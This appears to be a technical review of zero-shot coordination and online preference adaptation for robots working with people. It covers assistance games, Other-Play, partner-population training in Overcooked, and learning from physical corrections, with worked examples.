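# Zero-shot coordination and online adaptation for robots that work with people whose preferences are unknown

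## Helping a person whose preferences are unknown

A robot that loads a dishwasher for a stranger has to decide where each dish goes, and people differ about that. One person sorts by size and puts the large dishes in first so that more fits. Another sorts by colour and wants everything blue on the bottom shelf. Both rules fill the machine, and the robot cannot tell from the dishes which one this person follows. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study the general problem of how a machine can help someone when it cannot observe their preference, meaning what they want from the task or how they want it done.

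In zero-shot coordination, engineers train the robot beforehand, on data about many people or with many simulated partners, so that it works well with a new person from the start. In online adaptation, the robot changes its behaviour during the job in response to what that person does. Hybrid methods combine the two approaches by training a prior offline, meaning a set of initial assumptions about people, and then updating it during the interaction. Much of the evidence for all of these methods comes from simulated kitchens and simulated people, and it may not carry over to a real household.

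### The formal problem

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the dishwasher example as a task with a set of objects and a set of locations that each hold one object. At every step, the person picks an object, the robot places it, and the person corrects the placement if it is wrong. The task's state has a visible part, which object sits where, and a hidden part, a parameter θ that determines the person's reward function, the rule that scores placements. The person and the robot share this reward, but the robot cannot observe it. The robot therefore needs a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, that earns a high reward without access to the score.

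*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives an earlier and more general formulation, a game between a human and a robot that later authors call an assistance game. A starting state and a reward parameter θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is its probability distribution over θ.

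The person does not have to announce the preference in either version. The robot infers it from the person's actions and corrections, and what it infers depends on what it assumes about the person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot starts with every value equally likely. A person who acts as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that assumes the person is acting this way infers that θ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the same robot would have inferred that the two items are equally good and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore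 loses 0.02 on the person's turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from efficient behaviour in order to inform the robot.

The measure of success is regret: the reward lost over the whole interaction, compared with what the robot would have earned had it known the partner from the start. Over T steps,

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ reward at step t with the partner known − reward actually earned at step t ].

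If each misplaced dish adds one unit of regret, a robot that misplaces four dishes has a regret of four, whether it started badly or learned slowly. Newman and colleagues conclude that a robot can reduce its regret in two ways, by choosing good first actions and by adapting quickly afterwards.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares the joint performance of the human and the assistant with 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight would earn. One rule maps preferences to human actions, and the other maps human actions to the assistant's. The preference may change every round, provided that the changes do not react to the play. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithms keep regret against this benchmark to roughly T^(3/4), or √T if the two sides share a codebook beforehand, so the average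 shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can do the same for a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists think they are not. The guarantee assumes that the human follows a specified learning algorithm and that the assistant sees its reward after every round. A stranger working with a robot at a dishwasher follows no such algorithm and gives corrections instead of scores, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

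### Unknown strategy and unknown reward

A robot may not know a person's preferences, as in the dishwasher example, or it may share a known goal with the person but not know their strategy, meaning how they will act in the task. The literature often mixes these two cases.

The standard test for an unknown strategy is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out. A player can move in four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task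 Abstractions* (2025) describes two levels at which players can waste effort: both may fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, or they may block each other in a corridor. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and later experimenters have changed the recipes, but the game is still a simulation with no physical robot.

An artificial cook in this kitchen doesn't know whether its partner is about to fetch an onion or a dish, or which way they will walk around the counter. It doesn't need to work out what its partner values, because both get the same reward for soup. When a robot loads a dishwasher with a person, the person's actions may be entirely predictable (they hand over one dish after another), but the robot is unsure how much they value each possible placement.

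Mathematically, a partner's strategy affects the dynamics, while their preferences affect the reward function. The robot treats its partner as part of the environment, so a different strategy changes what tends to happen after the robot acts. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) notes that when a team shares a reward, new teammates change the dynamics but not the reward. Engineers can score every practice game of Overcooked, with any simulated partner, because they know the rules. They can't score a loaded dishwasher until they decide whose θ to use, and if the robot sorts the dishes neatly by the wrong rule, the result looks successful until the person starts moving them.

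Research on unknown rewards has its own test problems. In *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant sees the whole state of the house and infers the resident's goal from their actions. The method scores the assistant's choices by the probability that the goal is met, minus a penalty for acting. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a player construct a building in a Minecraft-based world without being told which building.

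Work on unknown preferences and work on zero-shot coordination have each tended to assume away the other's problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work the case where several pairs of policies are equally good and the human and robot may each follow a policy from a different pair. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the problem setting, including the reward, is common knowledge among the players, an assumption that *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) criticises as possibly unrealistic. A robot in a home will probably face both problems at once, and they are hard to tell apart from a person's behaviour. Someone who leaves a pan in the sink may want to wash it by hand, or may not have got to it yet. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) keeps the two apart by giving its model of the person separate hidden parameters for the reward function and for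 the person's biases. Most experiments vary only preferences or only strategies, so a high score with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked is evidence of how well a robot handles new strategies and, at best, indirect evidence of how well it handles unknown preferences.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Ad hoc teamwork is the older of the two research programmes. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged their field to build a single agent that collaborates well with unfamiliar teammates, without prior agreement, on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Their example is a group of strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. They also proposed a test for comparing two such agents. An evaluator draws a task, draws a team that can do it from a pool of competent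 agents, and replaces one random member with each candidate in turn. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool and that set of tasks, though the ranking may change with a different pool.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem to three assumptions. The agent has not coordinated with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares an objective, though a teammate may also have other objectives that do not conflict with the shared one.

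Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a narrower problem in which several designers separately build agents for a game they all know, without agreeing on how to play it. The agents then meet once, with no time to update their trained policies. Each designer can assume only that the others were preparing for the same kind of meeting.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a lever game to show how zero-shot coordination differs from ad hoc teamwork. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two players who choose among them at random match one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one both players can single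 out, so two agents prepared for zero-shot coordination will pull it. Now suppose that, in ad hoc teamwork, the partners come from a pool of self-play agents, which each trained with copies of itself and settled arbitrarily on one of the nine levers. The best response to that pool, meaning the policy that scores highest with it, is to pick among the nine at random, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns nothing.

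The strict sense of zero-shot coordination does not cover the person at the dishwasher, who has not been optimised for first encounters with robots, even though Hu and colleagues name humans as the partners they have in mind. Perhaps for that reason, later authors use the term more loosely. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) places its Overcooked games with people under zero-shot coordination. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards, while *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats the two terms as mostly synonymous and notes a disagreement over the exact formulation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) even applies the label to an agent that revises its estimate of the partner throughout the game, whereas Nigam excludes any online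 learning with the new team. In all these uses, the agent must work well with a new partner from the first step, without having interacted with that partner before. Adding a practice phase before scoring starts would create a different problem, which *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) lists separately as few-shot teamwork.

### Memory, selection and changed weights

Adaptation is an elastic word too, and covers at least three mechanisms.

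A neural network can treat two people differently without changing its weights, the numbers set during training, if its input includes the history of the episode. For example, its next action may differ depending on whether the last three blue dishes ended up on the bottom shelf or stayed on top. The policies in Hu and colleagues' formalism already work this way, choosing each action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. Treutlein and colleagues remark that in many settings the best zero-shot policies establish conventions with the partner within the episode. Newman and colleagues report "zero-shot" accuracy for a network that takes a history of up to 50 steps as input.

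The two approaches therefore differ by degree, and methods vary in how much of the robot's behavior the designers fix beforehand and how much they let the person change. A policy trained offline can still respond to the person it works with, and a robot that learns online can follow a rule that never changes. For example, the optimal robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues updates its belief about θ with every observation, but its mapping from state and belief to action is fixed before the person arrives.

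A robot can also choose among responses trained in advance. Stone and colleagues compared the ideal teammate to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of partner and a method for recognising the class. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* develops its responses in simulated play, sorting partners' behaviour into clusters and training an agent to respond to each one. During the game, the agent checks which cluster best predicts the partner's next action and shifts towards the matching response. Its performance measure is tracking regret, which compares the agent with a sequence of responses that may change a limited number of times, whereas static regret compares it with the single best response for the whole episode. Nigam's agent also has a library of policies but does not try to recognise the partner's class. At each step it takes the action with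 the highest value under any policy in the library.

The third mechanism changes the model's weights. Newman and colleagues tested this with a small linear model on simulated dishwasher-like tasks. After a correction, the update lowers the weight linking the object to the location the robot chose and raises the weight linking it to the location the person chose. They keep the model small because updating a large network takes a lot of computation, which would leave the robot idle while it updates. Changing weights can produce behaviour that no stored response contains, but the robot has to learn it from the few corrections the person provides.

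### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence from a person. Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses, that the person sorts by colour or that they sort by size, and gives colour a prior probability of 0.2. The person then moves a blue bowl from the top shelf to the bottom. Suppose this correction has a probability of 0.9 if they sort by colour and 0.1 if they sort by size, a likelihood ratio of 9. The new odds equal the old odds times this ratio. The odds that the person sorts by colour therefore rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. A second correction with the same ratio raises them to 20.25, a probability of 0.95.

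| Prior for "sorts by colour" | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot always follows the rule it considers more likely, the person sorts by colour, and the two rules disagree on every dish in a run. If the robot starts with a prior of 0.2 on the colour rule, it misplaces one dish and then switches to sorting by colour. If the person then leaves a dish where the robot put it, that is also evidence for the colour rule. With a prior of 0.001, the robot misplaces four dishes before switching. If each misplaced dish counts as one unit of regret, the lower prior adds three units, and after that the two robots behave alike.

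The factor of nine, like the prior, is an assumption about people. In an assistance game, the likelihood of each human action comes from a model of the human's whole policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies as a distinctive feature of these games. If people move dishes for many different reasons and the true ratio is two, two corrections justify a probability of only 0.5, but a robot that assumes nine will already have reached 0.95.

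If a preference has a prior probability of zero, no number of corrections will raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Few designers would set a prior to zero on purpose, but it can happen by omission, when a list of hypotheses or a library of responses has no entry for sorting by colour. A trained network's prior is in its weights, where it is hard to read. If no one in the training data sorted by colour, the network may respond to corrections as though the probability of that preference were close to zero. Newman and colleagues make a related criticism of policies trained purely offline, which is that they depend on the next person's preferences falling within the range that the training data covered.

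## The case for a policy that works from the first step

Many encounters between people and robots are too short for the robot to adapt. A robot and a pedestrian who meet in a corridor have a second or two to pick a side. Hu and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from several manufacturers, which meet in unfamiliar traffic every day and cannot agree on conventions first. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn to swerve either left or right, depending on chance in training. Two robots from separate training runs therefore crash half the time.

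Early mistakes also matter when the job is longer. A person who has to move every third dish the robot places may switch the robot off before it has learned anything. A single mistake with a hot pan or a knife can also hurt someone.

Engineers can also freeze a policy's weights and test that exact policy before selling the robot, first with thousands of simulated partners and then with volunteers. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues scored their agents with simulated partners held back from training, and used the scores to choose which agents to try with people. Such tests cover only the partners and situations that the engineers included, and a policy with memory may respond badly to a sequence of events that no test produced. But a policy whose weights keep changing in someone's kitchen is much harder to check before sale, because after a few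 weeks the robot is running a version that nobody has tested.

These arguments only help if the policy really is good with strangers, and the most obvious way of training one produces the opposite.

### Why self-play fails with strangers

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch it expects to be worth 3. Its human opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch with the best joint outcome, worth 8, and relies on its human partner to do their part. The partner blunders, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

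Self-play agents can fail even with partners who make no mistakes, because they settle on conventions that nobody else shares. In the lever game from the previous section, two copies that train together soon agree on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. Another pair, trained separately, probably agrees on a different one, so when an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, they usually score nothing. Strangers would do better with the 0.9 lever, but self-play trains agents not to choose it, because a pair that trains together can always earn more on another lever.

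Hu and colleagues designed a training method, Other-Play, that finds the 0.9 lever from the structure of the game. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever changes the rewards, so it is not. Other-Play trains the agent to score well with a partner that follows the same joint policy under a randomly chosen symmetry:

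J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here J is the pair's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. Suppose that each player pulls one of the nine equal levers with total probability p and the 0.9 lever with probability 1 − p. Even if the partner always favours the same lever among the nine, the random relabelling spreads that habit evenly over all of them. The players therefore match on one of the nine with probability p²/9, and their expected reward is

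p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)².

This comes to 0.11 when p is 1, 0.9 when p is 0, and less than 0.9 for every value of p in between. Both players can work this out without having met.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints about colour or rank. The colours are interchangeable, so during training each agent saw the game with its colours randomly swapped. Without Other-Play, a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points with its own training partner and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.32. When the agents also practised predicting which cards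 were playable, they scored 22.07 with Other-Play and 17.65 without it.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. On matched decks, Other-Play scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the study is small. The self-play agent was also far from the worst of its kind, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting weights. It trailed Other-Play only slightly when playing with other agents, but by a wide margin when playing with people.

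Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and household tasks offer few. Swapping the colours of the dishes, for example, is not a symmetry if the person wants the blue ones on the bottom shelf, because the swap changes the score. Treutlein and colleagues also found that several policies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure and still fail with one another. They suggest this may explain why an Other-Play agent scores about eight points lower in Hanabi with a stranger than with its training partner. They proved that a shared rule for breaking such ties solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it, but they argue that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements.

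### Training with a population of partners

Most later work aimed at human partners leaves the conventions in place and has the agent practise with many of them. Engineers first create a set of partners, either by imitating people or by running self-play several times. They then make the partners differ in habits and skill. Finally, they freeze the partners' weights and train the robot's policy as a best response to the whole set, maximising

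J(π) = E_{π_p ∼ P} [ S(π, π_p) ],

where P is the partner population and S is the total reward that the policy π can expect with the partner π_p. Because the partners cannot change, all the accommodation has to come from the robot's policy. A policy with memory can learn during training to tell these partners apart.

Carroll and colleagues built partners that imitate people. For each Overcooked kitchen, they collected about 16 games between pairs of humans and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from the state of the game. They made two of these human proxies for each kitchen from separate parts of the data, one to train with and one to test with. The proxies were crude, and some repeated an action endlessly, such as walking into the other player, until Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them act at random when stuck.

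Their agent started in self-play and gradually moved to practising with the training proxy. Paired with the test proxy, it scored far higher than agents trained only with themselves or one another, which struggled to match a plain imitation of a human player. With real people, it also outscored those agents in most kitchens, but by smaller margins than in simulation, and only some of the differences were statistically significant. A second experiment showed the risk of relying on a single model of the person. A planning algorithm did well when it had the exact proxy it was playing with, but with the other proxy it got stuck and scored much worse.

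Strouse and colleagues trained their agent without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, runs self-play 32 times from different random starting weights so that each partner can settle on its own conventions. It saves each partner before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. This gives the agent 96 frozen partners to train with, ranging from useless to expert, and the early versions require no extra training.

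The early versions were essential. When the agent played with a human proxy, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished partners. With an untrained partner that acted more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Also giving the partners different network designs did not improve the results further.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online to play 20 one-minute games each, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every second game, players compared their last two partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest overall, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a human proxy. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One player remarked that some partners "seemed to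 know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck. The comparison with human data is limited because the proxy came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which Strouse and colleagues set aside for testing. They also note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not produce agents that infer people's preferences in general.

Partners trained from different random starting weights can still end up with the same habits. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced maximum-entropy population training, which rewards partners more for actions that the population takes less often. A partner that takes action a in state s receives the game's reward plus a bonus of −α log π̄(a|s), where π̄ is the population's average policy and α sets the size of the bonus.

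*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how varied such populations are. The measure is zero if all partners choose actions with the same probabilities in the same situations, and it rises as those probabilities diverge. Across five kitchens, maximum-entropy populations averaged 0.336 and Fictitious Co-Play's averaged 0.309, so the bonus increased diversity modestly. In one kitchen, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners differed by only 0.005 and were practically duplicates, so a population that is varied on average can still contain fewer distinct partners than its size suggests.

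*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) measures variety by how badly partners score together. Its method, CoMeDi, trains each new partner to score well with itself and badly with the partners already in the set, which favours incompatible conventions. This can reward a partner for recognising outsiders and ruining the game on purpose. CoMeDi discourages such sabotage by also training the partner to play well from situations reached through a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar play. In an Overcooked study with people, the CoMeDi agent was the only one to beat the average score that participants achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The study also found that people followed several conventions, and that the one learned by ordinary self-play suited only half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered.

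**Generated partners.** However varied, these populations contain a finite number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead uses GAMMA, a generative model that can produce new partners on demand. One network compresses a record of a partner's play into a short string of numbers that represents the partner's style, and a second network predicts the partner's actions from that string and the state of the game. Sampling a new string produces a partner that was not in the data, often with a style between those of known partners. The robot's policy then trains with these generated partners. The generative model can learn from simulated partners, from recordings of people, or from simulated partners followed by a small amount of human data. One version also favours strings close to those of the recorded people.

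In the evaluation, 80 people played Overcooked on a web page with agents following nine different policies, in random order. GAMMA improved on the corresponding baselines with both simulated and human data, so recordings of people were not necessary for a gain. In a kitchen designed to allow several strategies, however, the version steered towards human data did not score significantly higher than an agent trained with an ordinary human proxy (p = 0.426). *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* builds on the same idea, but its agent keeps updating its estimate of the partner during play.

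### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Until recently, researchers usually trained and tested an agent in the same kitchen and varied only its partner. In 2025, Jha and colleagues reversed this with cross-environment training, in which an agent plays with itself in a stream of computer-generated kitchens. A convention that depends on the position of one counter is of little use when the counter moves every game, so training favours more general habits. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough for the agent to coordinate effectively with people, even though it had practised with no other partner. When Jha and colleagues also varied the partners, standard networks performed poorly.

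Zhang and colleagues made the combination work. They trained several self-play agents across generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and used six of them as partners for a new agent that also trained across kitchens. They also trained this new agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to track its partner to predict well. When they removed the prediction task, separately trained agents scored clearly lower when paired with each other.

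The first test was a simple simulated game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in a single environment failed when the goals moved. Agents given only cross-environment training handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method.

In the test with people, 73 participants played Overcooked in one of two kitchens, with one 200-timestep game for each of six methods. The combined method earned significantly more than every alternative, including Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and cross-environment training alone. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. The older single-kitchen methods had one advantage, because they had trained in the test kitchens and the combined method had not. But each person played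 only one short game per method, so the study measures first encounters and gives little evidence about performance after an hour of play.

The source of the improvement is less clear than the method's name suggests. The combined method's partners averaged 0.299 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of variety, slightly below the average for Fictitious Co-Play and well below CoMeDi's 0.429, so more varied behaviour within a given kitchen can't explain the result. Practice in many kitchens and the prediction task are more likely explanations. The agent also adjusts to the partner while its weights stay fixed. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, relying on the partner to help fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. It had detected the partner's general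 level of skill, but Zhang and colleagues found no comparably detailed representation of what a particular partner intended to do.

ROTATE, which Wang, Rahman and colleagues published in 2025, chooses training partners according to the agent's current weaknesses. A generator looks for a teammate with whom the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below that teammate's best response. The agent then practises with the new teammate, and the two steps alternate. Searching for high regret rather than low scores avoids wasting practice on teammates with whom any agent would score badly. In simulated two-player games that included Overcooked, ROTATE outperformed earlier methods with teammates that the agent had not met in training. Those teammates were also simulated, so the result is not yet evidence that ROTATE works better with people.

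Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the route that partners take through the task. They pick a situation that has occurred during training, such as standing in a particular spot with an onion, and penalise partners for coming close to it. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way. Blocking a situation that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, would produce an incompetent partner, so the method gradually learns not to block situations when doing so greatly reduces the reward. The robot's own policy trains only on the ordinary reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with partners that are avoiding a blocked situation.

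Kang and colleagues first tested state blocking in a game where four agents on a small grid must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign agents to goals, and self-play agents from separate runs tend to choose different ones. All the methods scored above 940 with their own training partners. With separately trained partners, state blocking scored 957, while the best alternative, Fictitious Co-Play, scored 236.

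The table gives average scores in four simulated Overcooked kitchens when separately trained agents of the same method play together.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
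| Cross-environment training | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking scores highest in every kitchen after 30 million training steps, compared with 100 million for GAMMA and 3 billion for cross-environment training. Fictitious Co-Play, from 2021, outscores both maximum-entropy training and GAMMA in every kitchen, so newer methods have not always been better. The rows are not strictly comparable, though, because each method is tested with partners trained by that same method. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method's settings for each environment but ran the official implementations of the earlier methods. In Counter Circuit, state blocking's score fell from 168 to 119 when the blocked situations were chosen uniformly at random, not far above Fictitious Co-Play's 107. It fell to 38 without any blocked partners.

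Forty people then played 60-second games without knowing which method controlled their partner. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the best ratings for smooth cooperation. This is good evidence that practising with partners who take unusual routes helps an agent cooperate with human strangers in Overcooked. Neither study included the other's method, so it is unknown whether state blocking beats Zhang and colleagues' combined method.

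### The mistake that a fixed response repeats

All of these methods are trained or judged on averages over partners, and a good average can hide a very bad result for one person. Suppose that 80% of the partners in a simulated dishwasher task sort by size and 20% sort by colour, and that the robot's policy ignores corrections. On dishes where the two rules disagree, its best response is to sort by size every time. It places 80% of those dishes correctly on average, but a person who sorts by colour has to move every one. After 20 such dishes with that person, the robot has a regret of 20, which keeps growing because the policy never adapts.

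A policy with memory can avoid this if training rewards it for doing so. When the training population includes colour sorters, the policy gets more reward by switching rules after a correction or two, and training can teach it to switch. If the population contains only size sorters, training doesn't reward switching, and corrections may have as little effect as they do on a prior of zero.

Such a gap in the population is easy to produce in Overcooked. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the game offers both onions and tomatoes, but in one kitchen tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained by self-play to maximise the score therefore all make onion soup. Partners with different starting weights may fetch the onions differently, and early checkpoints may fetch them badly, but none tries to make tomato soup. When a Fictitious Co-Play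 agent trained with these partners plays with a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, it spoils the person's soup. The paper concludes that the partner population must also include preferences that are inefficient by the game's own score. Engineers can add a partner that makes tomato soup once they have thought of one, but until they retrain the agent, its weights will not change and it will still make onion soup in the next game with the same person.

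## The case for learning from the person during the task

A partner population covers only the preferences that its engineers thought of, and a real kitchen involves more than they could easily list. There are more than a million ways (2²⁰) to assign twenty kinds of dish to two shelves, and people may also have preferences about the order of loading and whether to load the good knives.

Expertise doesn't settle such questions, because most of them have no right answer. A quicker way to make soup is quicker for every cook, but the right shelf for the mugs depends on what the person wants. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) add in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day.

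The person knows what they want and often shows it. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying coffee over their laptop will push the arm aside without describing a preference or learning an interface. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that robots traditionally waste this information. Under impedance control, a common way of making an arm safe to touch, the arm behaves like a spring. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, so the person has to keep pushing until the cup is on the table. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as a correction and used it to change the rest of the motion.

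### How much one action reveals

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model that links what people want to what they do. Most work on corrections uses the noisily rational model, in which a person usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

P(a | θ) = exp(β·Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′; θ))

Here θ is the person's preference, Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone with that preference, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. The probability of an action is therefore proportional to exp(β × value). Losey and colleagues justify this form with a maximum-entropy argument and by noting that cognitive scientists use it to model human behaviour.

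The number β sets how reliably people choose the better action. If pushing the arm away from the laptop is worth one unit more to the person than leaving it alone, they push 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the figure approaches 100%. In the earlier dishwasher example, where one correction multiplied the odds by nine, β is about 2.2 if the right shelf is worth one unit more than the wrong one.

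A robot that assumes a high β draws strong conclusions from a single push, even an accidental one, while a robot that assumes a low β needs many pushes before it changes its plan. The value of β has meaning only once the designer fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

The model's main simplification is to assume that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones and to ignore habitual errors, such as pulling the robot's arm slightly towards one's own body with every correction.

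### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the robot's path ξ with a list of features, Φ(ξ), such as its length or its distance from a laptop, each summed along the path. The preference θ gives each feature a weight, and the value of the path is θ·Φ(ξ). The robot has to estimate the weights while it moves.

It starts by working out which path the person had in mind. A push lasts a moment and touches the arm at one point, so the robot spreads its effect smoothly along the planned path ξ_R while keeping both ends fixed:

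ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H is the force of the push when it occurs and zero at all other times, μ sets how far the path bends, and A⁻¹ sets the shape of the bend. The result, ξ_H, is the robot's guess at the path the person intended.

The noisily rational model then gives the probability of that intended path for any set of weights. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible path, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum around the path that the robot was already following:

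P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp( θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² )

The last term reflects the effort of pushing, which people prefer to avoid. The formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

The robot also has a prior, a bell curve of variance α centred on its current estimate θ_old. Multiplying the two and taking logarithms leaves a quantity to maximise:

θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

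The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The robot changes each feature's weight by α times the difference in that feature between the two paths, so a feature that is higher on the corrected path gains weight. It then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup across a desk and scores paths by their shortness and their clearance from a laptop, both between 0 and 1. The weight on shortness stays at 1, the weight on clearance starts at 0, and α is 1. The robot considers only three paths: straight over the laptop, a narrow detour and a wide detour. A real planner would search a continuous range. The robot first chooses the straight path. The person nudges the arm, bending the path to a clearance of 0.3, so the clearance weight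 rises to 0.3 and the narrow detour now scores highest. If the person pushes again, raising the clearance from the narrow detour's 0.5 to 0.8, the weight rises to 0.6 and the robot switches to the wide detour.

| Path | Shortness | Clearance | Score before any push | Score after one push | Score after two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow detour | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | **1.05** | 1.20 |
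| Wide detour | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.97 | **1.24** |

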